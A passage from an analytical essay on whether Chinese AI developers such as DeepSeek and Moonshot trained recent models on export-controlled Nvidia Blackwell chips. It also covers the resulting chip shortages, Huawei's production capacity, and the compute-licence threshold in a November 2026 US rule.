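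Huawei's chips are more important for running V4 than for training it. Huawei confirmed on 24 April that its Ascend systems would support the model. DeepSeek had written parts of V4's software in a language that makes code easier to move between chips, and had used Ascend hardware to test the program that handles traffic between experts. It also used 4-bit numbers in post-training and for generating replies. A Chinese blogger quoted by ChinaTalk saw this as preparation for domestic chips, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips support 4-bit numbers too, so the choice doesn't show which chips DeepSeek was using.

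Reports disagree about which Nvidia chips DeepSeek uses. The Information wrote in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next big model, although American rules have never let Nvidia sell them to China. A senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs of their use. The official gave no public evidence. But ChinaTalk wrote in April that DeepSeek was "stuck using old Hoppers".

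In November 2026 Will DePue published the first technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model's parameters with random-looking values. Training changes these values but leaves traces of them. DePue recovered the traces from published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them.

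Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. DePue confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for the smaller version of V4 and for Kimi K3.

This is much stronger evidence than an anonymous statement, because others can repeat the analysis on the published parameters. The change from Hopper to Blackwell at all four companies also makes a coincidence less likely. But the method identifies only the chips that created the initial values, and a developer could create these on one machine and train the model on others. DePue says the result supports the conclusion that the companies trained on Blackwell but does not prove it.

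A training-cost figure also doesn't show where the chips were. If DeepSeek had them in Inner Mongolia, somebody must have broken American law to get them there, but if it rented them in Malaysia, it may have done nothing illegal. The American government alleges that Moonshot got access both ways, by buying Blackwell systems and by renting time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026), *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The legal status of past rentals is now contested too, because Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about them in the November rule open to challenge.

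Whatever the route, V4 and K3 are poor examples of what Chinese developers can do without advanced American chips. V3 is a better example, but it was trained on a chip nearly as good as the H100.

### Evidence of a shortage in China

DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users in early 2025, after its app became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it lacked the chips to serve everyone. In April 2026 DeepSeek said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how many requests the larger version of V4 could handle, and that it expected to cut the price considerably once Huawei delivered more chips in the second half of the year. Sources told 36Kr that DeepSeek had also postponed work on generating images and other media because it was short of computing power and cash.

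American developers also run short of chips. OpenAI had to limit the use of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it did not have enough GPUs. A shortage at a Chinese company therefore does not prove that export controls caused it. But OpenAI could buy more of the best chips as soon as Nvidia made them, while DeepSeek had to wait for Huawei to make chips, look for them abroad or obtain them illegally.

Huawei cannot yet replace the American chips that China is barred from buying. American officials estimated that it could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American chip production after adjusting for quality. The House committee describes Huawei's earlier 910C as comparable to the H100 and blames low output on China's lack of advanced manufacturing equipment, which separate controls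 restrict. Those controls may matter more in the long run than the rules on finished chips, because they limit how quickly Chinese production can replace imports.

The clearest estimate of how much overseas chips help a Chinese developer comes from Moonshot. The company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. If each new flagship is 64 days behind the leaders at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and the lag then grows until the next one, Moonshot's best model would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months. With one release a year, it would be about eight months behind on average.

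This is an anonymous account of what a company expects, not a measurement. Moonshot may not lose all its access, and it could respond by using Huawei chips, buying licensed H200s or finding more efficient methods. Z.ai's experience also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. Its flagship GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, missed its planned November release. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

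Moonshot's expectation is consistent with the low cost of its final runs, because a company can have enough money for a run but not enough chips. At V3's training speed, pre-training K3 would cost perhaps $16 million to $32 million, but it would take 5 to 11 months on a cluster of V3's size. Moonshot needs far more chips than that to finish in reasonable time, and it also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users.

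The November rule has a threshold that shows how small V3's run was by current standards. A data centre needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

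ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would exceed this limit more than 45 times over, even if each were no faster than an H100. V3's cluster would have exceeded it by a factor of 2.7. But a developer could repeat V3's final training run on 760 rented H100s in about five months, and the data centre would not need a licence under this threshold.
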